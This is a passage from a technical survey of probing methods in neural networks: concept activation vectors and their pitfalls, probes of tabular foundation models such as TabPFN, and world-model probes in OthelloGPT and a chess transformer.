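With new backgrounds, the standard probe does little better than guessing. The pasted images look unnatural, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the distribution shift. But the segmentation probe loses only about four points on the same images, which suggests that the standard probe's main problem is its dependence on the background. None of the probes gets more than 61% right. Making the probes translation-invariant slightly improves nearly every result, but it leaves 2,048 weights, still far more than 100 images can determine.

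The robustness measure is less informative. It is defined as

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

where Δz is the change in the activations when the image is altered. All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction in a space this large would score about 0.997. High robustness therefore cannot show that a probe has found its concept.

### Position in the image

The ordinary probes have a separate weight for each channel at each position, so they can learn where an object tends to be. Probes for "building" often relied on an upper corner of the picture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think this corner may indicate whether there is sky. The translation-invariant probes relied on it much less.

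Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced the effect deliberately. They generated images of coloured shapes and trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs built from pictures with stripes on the left had high TCAV scores for this class, while those built from pictures with stripes on the right often had no significant effect. A researcher who happened to collect only pictures with stripes on the right might conclude that stripes don't matter. Nicolson and colleagues recommend putting the CAV's weights back into the image grid and plotting their size at each position to see which areas the vector depends on.

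Some problems with CAVs arise because images have positions on a grid and backgrounds that can be swapped. Go boards pose a similar problem, since Leela Zero apparently uses different channels for ladders running in different directions. Text has no grid, but a language researcher who probes one token must still choose which one. Only the general idea behind the remedies carries over to text. Summing a channel over a photograph works because a convolutional network treats different parts of the image in nearly the same way, but the tokens of a sentence play different roles. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that language probes could instead be trained to ignore changes in spelling, capitalisation or even language. The other problems with CAVs are common to probing in general.

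### Concepts that occur together

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found that the CAVs for high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth are very similar in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which these features often appear together. The paper's remedy is to fit all the vectors together, with a penalty for those that are not at right angles to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors become random directions that no longer match their concepts. Right angles may also be the wrong goal for connected concepts such as smiling and high cheekbones, since smiling raises the cheeks.

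Nicolson and colleagues tested how such entanglement affects TCAV. In one version of their artificial images, only triangles could be red. For a network trained on these images, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class was not defined by colour. They call the score misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, whatever their colour. But the network may have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without needing it, and then the high score would be correct. Testing this would require red squares, which the network had never seen in training.

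The choice of negative examples can also change what a CAV means. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and built CAVs for signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 images each. With random images as negatives, these CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%. The TCAV scores also looked sensible, with irregular structures counting towards melanoma across layers. But the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept, probably because they shared the same negatives. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of scores could be interpreted. They recommend checking whether the similarities between CAVs match what is known about the concepts.

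### A good detector can point the wrong way

Suppose one activation rises with both a plaster on the skin and the brightness of the photograph, and another rises with brightness alone:

a₁ = plaster + brightness, a₂ = brightness

The best detector for the plaster is a₁ − a₂, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels the brightness. But adding a plaster to the photograph moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. If the network's score for some class depends only on a₂, with gradient (0, 1), its sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative. TCAV would then wrongly indicate that plasters lower the class score, although adding one doesn't change it.

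Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, address this with the Pattern-CAV. For yes/no concepts, it is the average activations for images with the concept minus the average for images without it. If brightness is unrelated to plasters, brightness cancels out, leaving (1, 0). They tested the method by adding artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, to medical images and recording how the activations changed. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, another image classifier, the Pattern-CAV was closer to this change than the standard CAV was, but the standard CAV was better at distinguishing images with the concept from those without it.

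The Pattern-CAV also helped repair a VGG16 network that had learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for melanoma. Before retraining, 62% of the evidence for the network's predictions came from the timestamp area. Retraining the network to ignore a standard CAV reduced this share to 55%, and using the Pattern-CAV instead reduced it to 26%. On two other networks, the Pattern-CAV lowered the share by only two or three percentage points.

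Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, however, found that the difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy of their methods and did not improve with more training data. The two results are compatible because averaging removes variation unrelated to the concept but keeps anything that usually occurs with it. If 99 of 100 horses stand in a field, the average includes the field, and one horse on a beach hardly changes it. A Pattern-CAV is therefore better for changing a network's activations when the examples are free of confounders, but a classifier may be better for detecting the concept.

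### Layers that disagree

A researcher can build a CAV at any layer, and different layers may give conflicting results. In a ResNet50 trained on everyday images, Nicolson and colleagues could decode stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. At one late layer, stripes seemed to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely predictions, but at earlier layers they had no apparent effect. Across 16 concepts and 6 classes, the layers were evenly split on the direction of the influence in 2.1% of cases. In 14%, at least a quarter of the layers gave a different direction from the rest.

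Some inconsistency is unavoidable because networks are not linear. Two CAVs, v₁ and v₂, in different layers would be equivalent only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

where a are the earlier layer's activations and f is the computation between the layers. Many networks replace negative values with zero, and this alone breaks the rule. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the rule can hold only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly along v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

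They recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the vectors from all layers into one and reports that this makes the results more consistent. But a combined vector may hide a real difference between layers, because a concept can affect the output through one layer's activations and not another's.

### Scores that stay noisy

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilize in the same way, because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. If an image's true sensitivity is close to zero, like that of image B in the zebra example, its estimated sensitivity can keep changing sign however small the remaining error in the vector is. Wenkmann and Garreau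 therefore recommend dividing the random examples into several sets, building a CAV from each and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue for using all the examples to build one CAV and changing the score instead. They replace each image's yes/no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the sensitivity caused by the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. If τ is 0.2 for all four zebra images, the scores for the two vectors are 0.71 and 0.56, instead of 0.75 and 0.50. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, a version of this score has the same average as the one from divided examples and about a third less variance. So dividing the examples makes sense for the original TCAV score, but the smooth score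 makes it unnecessary.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N in a sentiment classifier based on BERT and in SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, as it had in ResNet50. The TCAV scores stayed noisy in most settings. The 1/N result transferred from images to text, but it concerns only how much the vectors vary between samples. With enough examples, a CAV will settle on a stable direction even if that direction represents a confounder. Researchers also have to work out again, for each new architecture and layer, how many examples they need for a given level of stability.

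## Probing models of tabular data

In a table, each row describes a case, such as a patient, and each column a property, such as age. Reordering the columns doesn't change the data, whereas reordering the pixels in an image or the words in a sentence does. The third column might hold blood pressure in one table and the size of a loan in another, so a probe weight attached to that column means nothing outside its own table.

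Many tabular models cannot be probed in the usual sense. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) notes that ensembles of decision trees have long dominated tabular prediction and remain strong. Each tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the columns, and the ensemble combines these predictions. Every tree takes the original columns as input, not the output of an earlier tree, so the ensemble has no layers in which a concept could become easier to read.

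Neural networks do have such layers. Researchers have probed networks trained on a single kind of record, where each column always means the same thing, as well as newer models that can take almost any table as input.

### Concepts in hospital records

In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted concept vectors to the records of 47,296 intensive-care patients. Their network processes a record hour by hour, with up to 70,770 measurements, prescriptions and other entries for each hour. It predicts whether the patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.80. The network is recurrent, so it carries its activations forward and updates them every hour.

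Clinical concepts develop over time, so the researchers had to choose which hours to probe as well as which patients. They tried the last hour of a chosen window, every hour in it, and the change from its start to its end. Using every hour worked best on the rest of the record.

Mincu and colleagues chose their negative examples with unusual care. One concept was the use of NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. The positive examples were patients who received an NSAID and later developed kidney injury, and the negative examples were patients who developed kidney injury without receiving an NSAID. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting the injury. They also matched the two groups on age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and deaths in hospital.

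A concept for antibiotics, built in a similar way, served as a proxy for infection. Probes for this concept beat probes trained on shuffled labels, but they were only 61–65% accurate. The network's input includes prescriptions, so a program that searched the full record would be right every time. The network had apparently not kept this information in a form that a linear probe could easily read.

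As a check, Mincu and colleagues also probed for kidney injury itself. The probe was accurate on hours like those it was trained on, but less accurate over patients' entire stays. They suggest that other hours may not contain the same signals. The labels may also explain part of the drop, because the researchers counted every hour of an affected patient's stay as positive, including hours when the kidneys still worked normally.

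Probes for the patient's sex, which was not an input, did no better than chance. An earlier study had found that a similar network performed worse for women. Mincu and colleagues argue that the probe result does not show that their network ignores sex, since the patients may have varied too much or the window may have missed the relevant hours. They also warn about confirmation bias, because a researcher can keep adjusting the examples until a concept appears.

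### Regions instead of directions

A concept vector works only if a flat boundary can separate examples with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a network to arrange its activations this way. Suppose an image classifier has two activations in its last layer, with tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify them all. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so a linear probe for stripes fails. The four positions with queens in the toy network had the same problem.

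Crabbé and van der Schaar instead represent a concept by the region where its examples are denser than the others:

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h⁺) − average of κ(h, h⁻)

Here h is a list of activations, h⁺ and h⁻ are those of the positive and negative examples, and κ is a kernel, a function that returns a larger number the closer its two inputs are. The concept's region is where ρ is positive. In practice, a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples, approximates the region's boundary. The TCAR score for a class is the share of its examples that fall inside the region.

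On handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, this classifier was considerably more accurate than a linear one. TCAR scores also correlated more strongly than TCAV scores with how often each class actually has each concept (0.86 to 1.00, against 0.52 to 0.74). But this comparison favours TCAR by design, because any accurate detector will find a concept about as often as it occurs, even if the network never uses it. Unlike TCAR scores, TCAV scores reflect a concept's effect on the prediction, which need not match the concept's frequency.

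### Did a network rediscover cancer grades?

Crabbé and van der Schaar also trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The inputs were age, a blood test, the tumour's clinical stage and two Gleason scores, which rate how abnormal the tumour tissue looks. Doctors combine the two scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which was not an input. Linear probes on the network's second-to-last layer, using 250 positive and 250 negative examples per grade, detected the grades with 90–100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly identified the grades.

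The grade, however, is a fixed function of two of the inputs, the Gleason scores. The paper encodes categories as yes/no columns. If it treats the Gleason scores this way, with one column for each possible value, a linear probe could identify most of the grades from the raw inputs alone.

| Grade | First and second Gleason scores | Could a linear probe on the input be perfect? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total of 6 or less | Yes |
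| 2 | 3 and 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 and 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Total of 8 | No |
| 5 | Total of 9 or 10 | Yes |

For grade 2, the probe can give a weight of 1 to "first score is 3" and to "second score is 4". Only grade 2 patients then reach a sum of 2. Grade 4 is harder because its three combinations, 3 + 5, 4 + 4 and 5 + 3, use the same six columns as 3 + 3, 4 + 5 and 5 + 4. The two sets therefore always have the same total weight, so the grade 4 sums can't all be above a threshold while the other three are all below it.

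Grade 4 is therefore the only grade for which perfect accuracy would show that the network had made it easier to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar do not report a probe on the raw input, which would have settled the question for all five grades. They checked that the probes' regions depended mostly on the Gleason scores and that higher grades went with higher predicted mortality, but a network that used the two scores sensibly without ever forming a grade would pass both checks.

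### A model that takes a whole table as input

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions by in-context learning. It takes a complete table of labelled rows plus some new, unlabelled rows as input, and predicts the missing labels in a single pass. Its developers trained it on many synthetic tables generated by random systems of cause and effect. "Fitting" TabPFN to a table means supplying the table as input, which leaves the weights unchanged.

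Version 2 treats each cell as a token with 192 activations. Its 12 layers alternate between attention within a column, which compares rows, and attention within a row, which combines columns. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that shuffling the columns could still change a model's accuracy on a dataset by up to eight percentage points.

This resembles how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, but Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, list important differences. Language models generate text one token at a time and learn facts from real text, such as the link between Paris and France. TabPFN treats its rows as an unordered set and was trained mostly on synthetic data, so it must get nearly everything it needs to know about a table from the table itself.

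### Two ways to probe for a coefficient

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, tested whether TabPFN v2's activations reveal the rule behind a table. They generated tables in which

z = αx + βy

and tried to decode α and β. These coefficients are properties of an entire table. Every row shares them, and no single row is enough to determine them.

The researchers used two designs. The sizes in the fourth row of the comparison assume tables with 100 rows and 192 activations for each x and y cell.

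| | Separate tables | One combined table |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN's input | One table at a time, each with its own α and β | All the tables joined, plus a "switch" column whose value identifies the pair of coefficients |
| One example for the probe | A whole table | A single new row |
| Size of the probe's input | Rows × columns × 192 | Columns × 192, without the switch column |
| Size for 100 rows | 38,400 | 384 |
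| Result | Poor accuracy, even on the training examples | High r² on training and test rows, rising sharply at layer 6 and falling at the last layer |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently for each table. The results are compatible with this but can't establish it, because the designs differ in too many other ways.

The failure on the training examples is especially puzzling because, as with the image probes, a linear probe with this many inputs can normally fit any labels on up to 38,401 examples. Even if every table had its own code, the probe should have memorised the training tables and failed only on new ones. Unless the study used tens of thousands of tables, the poor training accuracy points to a problem with how the researchers fitted the probe.

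The first design also gives each row position its own weights, although the seventeenth row of one table doesn't correspond to the seventeenth row of another. Averaging the activations over rows would remove this problem and shrink the probe's input to the size used in the second design.

The positive result on the combined table has a different weakness, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. All rows with the same switch value share the same α, so the probe may identify which original table a row came from, using what they call a dataset-specific signature, and recall that table's coefficient. Leaving out the switch column does not prevent this, because attention can copy its value into the other cells. Two tests could check for this problem, but Gupta and colleagues describe neither. A researcher could adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task by giving each switch value a random number and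 testing whether the probe predicts it equally well, or could train the probe on some coefficient pairs and test it on others.

They also found that r² fell when they used deeper neural networks as probes, which they interpret as evidence of a linear encoding. The linear probe's high score does show that a linear probe is enough. The drop in r² adds little evidence, because it probably came from poorly fitted neural probes, as in the chess transformer study.

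### Reading a property across separate tables

Two other studies decoded properties of whole datasets with a single probe that worked across many of them. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on short sequences of examples, each sequence generated by its own linear rule. They then froze the transformer and trained probes to recover the rule's coefficients, as estimated by least squares from the examples so far. The probes worked on sequences they had not seen. An intermediate quantity in the least-squares formula became readable at around layer 7 of 16, and the coefficients at around layer 12.

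The probe first learned which positions in the sequence to read and combined the activations there into one list. It then passed that list to a linear model or a small neural network, and the neural network did better. The control was a transformer trained on sequences that all followed the same rule, so it did not have to learn from the examples. Probes of the control transformer were much worse at recovering the intermediate quantity.

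That transformer was trained only on linear rules, so it may have been more likely than TabPFN to develop a common code. But *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) obtained a similar result with TabPFN v2. The study trained a single decoder on millions of synthetic tables to recover which columns cause which others. The decoder uses attention to combine information from any number of rows, in any order. It worked best on activations from layers 4 to 6, and worse on an untrained TabPFN and on TabPFN's initial embeddings.

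This decoder has 3.6 million trainable parameters, so it can do a lot of computation itself, and the study found that its design mattered about as much as TabPFN's training. The study therefore shows that information about causes is accessible across tables, but not that a simple probe could find it. Together, the two studies suggest that the probe for α and β may have failed more because of its design than because of TabPFN.

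### Multiplying before adding

Gupta and colleagues also probed for a quantity that differs from row to row, the product a·b in tables where z = a·b + c. A linear probe could decode it from the middle layers, with r² rising sharply at layer 6 and falling at the last layer. A weighted sum of a, b and c can't compute a product, so this result is better evidence of computation by the network than the cancer grades were.

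The researchers infer that TabPFN computes z = a·b + c by following the order of operations, first multiplying and then adding c. But because a·b = z − c, a linear probe can recover the product from any layer that contains both the answer z and c. In the cell for the missing label, their probes could already decode a·b, c and z by layer 5. The results therefore don't show that the product came before the answer. Researchers could test the order by changing the product in an early layer and checking whether the prediction changes by the same amount.

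Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, intervened on TabPFN-2.5 using the same formula. They computed the average difference between activations for ordinary rows and for the same rows with b set to 0, then added it to the network's activations. The difference had a fairly similar direction in two separate samples (cosine similarity 0.71), but adding it did not make predictions for new rows more accurate. They attribute this to in-context learning, arguing that TabPFN works out the task anew from each table, while language models have reusable directions for tasks. The contrast may be less sharp than they suggest, since directions in language models can change within a single conversation.

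The experiment may also have been impossible to pass. The values of a and b vary independently around zero, so once b is set to 0, the missing product is as likely to be negative as positive. Adding the same vector to every row can't restore the product, regardless of how the network represents multiplication.

### When class labels become readable

Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFNv2 with two other models that take whole labelled tables as input. Mitra also treats each cell as a token, but its design makes column order irrelevant. TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector, then compares the rows in 12 further layers. Across 49 classification datasets, the three models were almost equally accurate, at 85.4% for TabPFNv2, 86.0% for Mitra and 86.4% for TabICLv2.

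The researchers fitted a new logistic probe for every dataset and layer to predict each row's class label, so no probe had to work on more than one table. In TabPFNv2, the probes' average accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9, and Mitra showed a similar late jump. In TabICLv2, a probe already scored 0.81 on the compressed row vectors, before the 12 layers that hold about 95% of the model's parameters.

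The low scores in TabPFNv2's earlier layers are suspicious. A probe that scores 0.47 does slightly worse than always guessing the most common class, which would be right about half the time. Yet the raw columns clearly carry information about the class, since copying the label of the most similar row in the raw table gives the same answer as TabPFNv2 78% of the time.

The choice of training rows may explain this. According to their main description, Biloš and colleagues trained the probes on rows whose labels were part of TabPFNv2's input and tested them on rows without labels. If the training rows' activations include the label, a probe can learn to read it directly, which doesn't help on the test rows. The jump at layer 9 may then mark where the test rows' activations start to resemble those of labelled rows, rather than where the classes first become readable.

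Rezaei Balef and colleagues avoided the problem by training probes only on rows whose labels the model had not received. They also trained a separate decoder for each layer in six tabular models, including TabPFNv2. These decoders performed well on early layers, where the models' original decoders did not. The layer at which a class label can be decoded therefore depends partly on the decoder.

### Frozen and retrained probes after removing a block

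Biloš and colleagues also removed single blocks from the models and tested two kinds of probe. A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the intact model, while a retrained probe learns new weights after the removal. In TabPFNv2, they removed only the part of a block that comes after attention. The table shows how far probe accuracy fell, in percentage points.

| Block removed | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
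|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, block 9 | 32.9 | 6.3 |
| TabPFNv2, block 0 (the first) | 37.6 | About 40 |
| TabICLv2, last block of the row compression | 25.7 | 6.0 |

Without block 9 of TabPFNv2 or the compression block of TabICLv2, a retrained probe could still read the class, but not along the direction the frozen probe used. A monitoring system with a frozen probe could fail in the same way after a change to the network, though retraining the probe would fix it. The retrained result for block 9 comes from only 11 of the datasets, but the gap between the retrained and frozen probes is large.

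Block 0 is different, and the evidence that much class information survives its removal is weak. Biloš and colleagues write that the information survives in a form the later layers can't use. But retraining the probe did not make the loss any smaller, and the retrained probe was less accurate than always guessing the most common class.

Frozen probes can also fail when applied to a different layer of an intact model. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that a probe trained at one layer generally worked better at later layers than at earlier ones. They infer that later layers keep most of the existing features while adding new ones.

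### Equal accuracy, different readouts

To find out how each model turns its activations into a prediction, Biloš and colleagues looked for simple rules that reproduce its output. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the best rule was a vote at layer 9:

p(c) = Σ a_i, summed over the labelled rows i in class c

where a_i is the share of attention that the new row pays to row i, averaged over the layer's attention heads. If a new row pays 60% of its attention to one row labelled "yes", 30% to a row labelled "no" and 10% to another "yes" row, the vote gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. When the researchers made TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 uniform, its accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the same as guessing the most common class. The vote is therefore more than a convenient description, at least for TabPFNv2.

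For TabICLv2, the best rule was to average the final activations of the labelled rows in each class and choose the class whose average is closest to the new row's activations. The researchers then applied each rule and a newly fitted linear classifier to all three models.

| Model | Own accuracy | Attention vote | Nearest class average | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 61.7% |
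| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

Using TabICLv2's rule on TabPFNv2 loses 33 points, and the reverse swap loses nearly 40. Each rule uses the activations and attention of the model it is applied to, so it carries over no weights that could fail to match. The swap therefore tests whether a method transfers, unlike experiments that move fitted probes between architectures. A linear classifier can read the class from the final layer of TabICLv2 but not from that of TabPFNv2, although the two models predict the class equally well.

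The size of the drop depends on the pair of models. Mitra uses the same voting rule as TabPFNv2, but replacing that rule with the nearest class average lowers Mitra's score by only nine points. Two models that appear to have the same readout can therefore differ in how much a linear probe can recover from them.

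## Board games learned from sequences of moves

TabPFN is a transformer, like most language models, but its inputs and training task are different. A network that learns a board game from written lists of moves is more like a language model because it also predicts the next token, and software can still compute an exact label for every position. If a finding from AlphaZero, which receives the board directly, fails in such a network, the likely reason is the change of architecture or training task. A finding that holds in such a network but fails in a language model probably fails because of the change from a small game to text.

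### OthelloGPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, OthelloGPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has 8 layers, 512 activations per token and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, since the four central squares start full. Nothing in the input indicates that the squares form a grid, that there are two colours or that discs flip. The main training set was 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had no strategy to learn. Its best possible prediction was to give every legal move the same probability.

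After training, OthelloGPT's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then probed for the state of each square: black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, but on the untrained network they did hardly better than the linear ones, so their accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board in an essentially non-linear form.

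### One square under two sets of labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had been inaccurate because of how the discs were labelled. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so it only needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move. When they relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from that player's point of view, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with never more than 75.0% using black and white labels.

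Suppose a game begins C5, E6, F4, C3, with Black moving first. The disc on E4 starts white, and Black's move to F4 flips it. Let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Last move | Next to move | Colour of E4 | Relative label | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | White | Mine | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| E6 | Black | White | Yours | −1 | 1 | −1 |
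| F4 | White | Black | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C3 | Black | Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the activations contain m and t, a linear probe for the relative label can read m and always be right. The disc's colour is the product m × t, and no weighted sum of m and t can separate the two black rows from the two white ones. The toy network's two queens posed the same problem. A non-linear probe can compute the product. The same activations can therefore lead to the conclusion "linear" with relative labels and "not linear" with colour labels. The colour labels also become linear if the probe is fitted only to positions where Black is to move, because t is then constant.

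The linear probes may also have picked up almost nothing about colour, despite their 75% accuracy. About 53% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%. Whether a square is occupied is easy to read because a filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to register which moves have occurred.

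Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. That representation is linear if the researcher probes for the squared distance, but not if the researcher probes for the distance itself. The rules of Othello suggest which label is better, at least in hindsight, but a researcher who probes a language model for truth has no such rules to work from.

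The linear representation does not require a deep network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also used relative labels, and their linear probes worked even on a single-layer version of OthelloGPT.

### Editing the board

Both groups tested whether OthelloGPT uses the board that their probes decode. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the non-linear probe reported a different state for one square. Nanda and colleagues added the linear probe's direction for the new state to the activations at every layer. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's top N predictions should be those moves. The table shows the average number of errors, counting illegal moves included in the top N and legal moves left out.

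| Edit | Probe | Errors before the edit | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | Non-linear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards that no legal game can reach | Non-linear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edits in the second half of the game | Linear | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The unreachable boards are the most demanding test because no training game could have contained them. As with Leela's look-ahead, the edits show that the network uses what the probes decode, but unlike Leela, this network learned in the same way as a language model.

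But the network also uses something other than the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes had every square right with the first at which the predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, and more often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that OthelloGPT has more than one way of finding legal moves. A probe can therefore find a concept that affects the output and still miss part of how the network produces it.

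### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

Li and colleagues also trained a version of OthelloGPT on about 112,000 games between people. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even their non-linear probes were wrong on at least 9.4% of squares. This left open whether clear representations of the board arise only from huge sets of random games.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The networks read each game one character at a time, in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16.

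In Karvonen's chess network, linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% on an untrained copy. Karvonen avoided the labelling problem by fitting separate probes for White's and Black's moves. The result shows that a network trained on human games can learn a clear representation of the board. Karvonen suspects that the Othello network trained on human games had too few of them, but this comparison does not prove it, because the game changed along with the amount of data.

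To test whether the chess network uses its internal representation of the board, Karvonen picked the piece it was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. This edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without the edit, most illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. The remaining errors may be partly side effects of the edit, since removing one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' outputs.

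Karvonen also probed for the White player's rating. Unlike the earlier concepts, a rating can only be estimated from the moves, because players with different ratings can play identical games. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained copy, so some of the signal is easy to read even when the network has not been trained.

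The "skill" direction is the network's average activations in games by strong players minus its average activations in games by weak players. Adding this direction to the activations raised the network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, and that the network continues in that style unless the added direction counteracts it. Subtracting the direction cut the win rate in normal games to 11.9%. The gain is better evidence than the loss, since many disturbances could make a network play worse but few would make it play better.

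### When the same board leads to different moves

A network may predict legal moves and let a probe read the board without tracking the game consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that keeps no record of the board and always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will still predict valid moves in more than 99% of states. Detecting this failure requires looking at much longer continuations.

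They therefore propose two tests, which need only the model's outputs:

- *Compression.* Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. Dropping discs in columns 1 and 2 gives the same column heights as dropping them in columns 2 and 1, so a model that accepts a continuation after one order and rejects it after the other has made an error.
- *Distinction.* Two sequences that lead to different states should allow different continuations. The score compares the shortest continuations that really tell the two states apart with the ones that do so according to the model.

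Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models' predicted next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the street map implied by the models' outputs contained impossible streets, and the models' routes failed when the researchers introduced detours. A probe for location could have scored well without revealing either problem.

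In Othello, the result depended on the training games. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that a network can fail even when its moves are almost always legal and its board can be decoded almost perfectly. The taxi models are a better example, because the championship model's illegal moves and higher probe errors already set it apart from the model trained on random games.

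### A bag of heuristics

Even the copy trained on random games may not compute the board systematically. According to one account, it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one early neuron responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This rule can be wrong, since the move to A4 may have trapped discs in another direction and left this row unchanged. Other parts of the network then have to outweigh the neuron.

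In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how many neurons follow such rules by predicting each neuron's activation with a decision tree that checks at most four facts about the board. In layer 5, the trees reached an r² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when these neurons were replaced with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the neurons were deleted.

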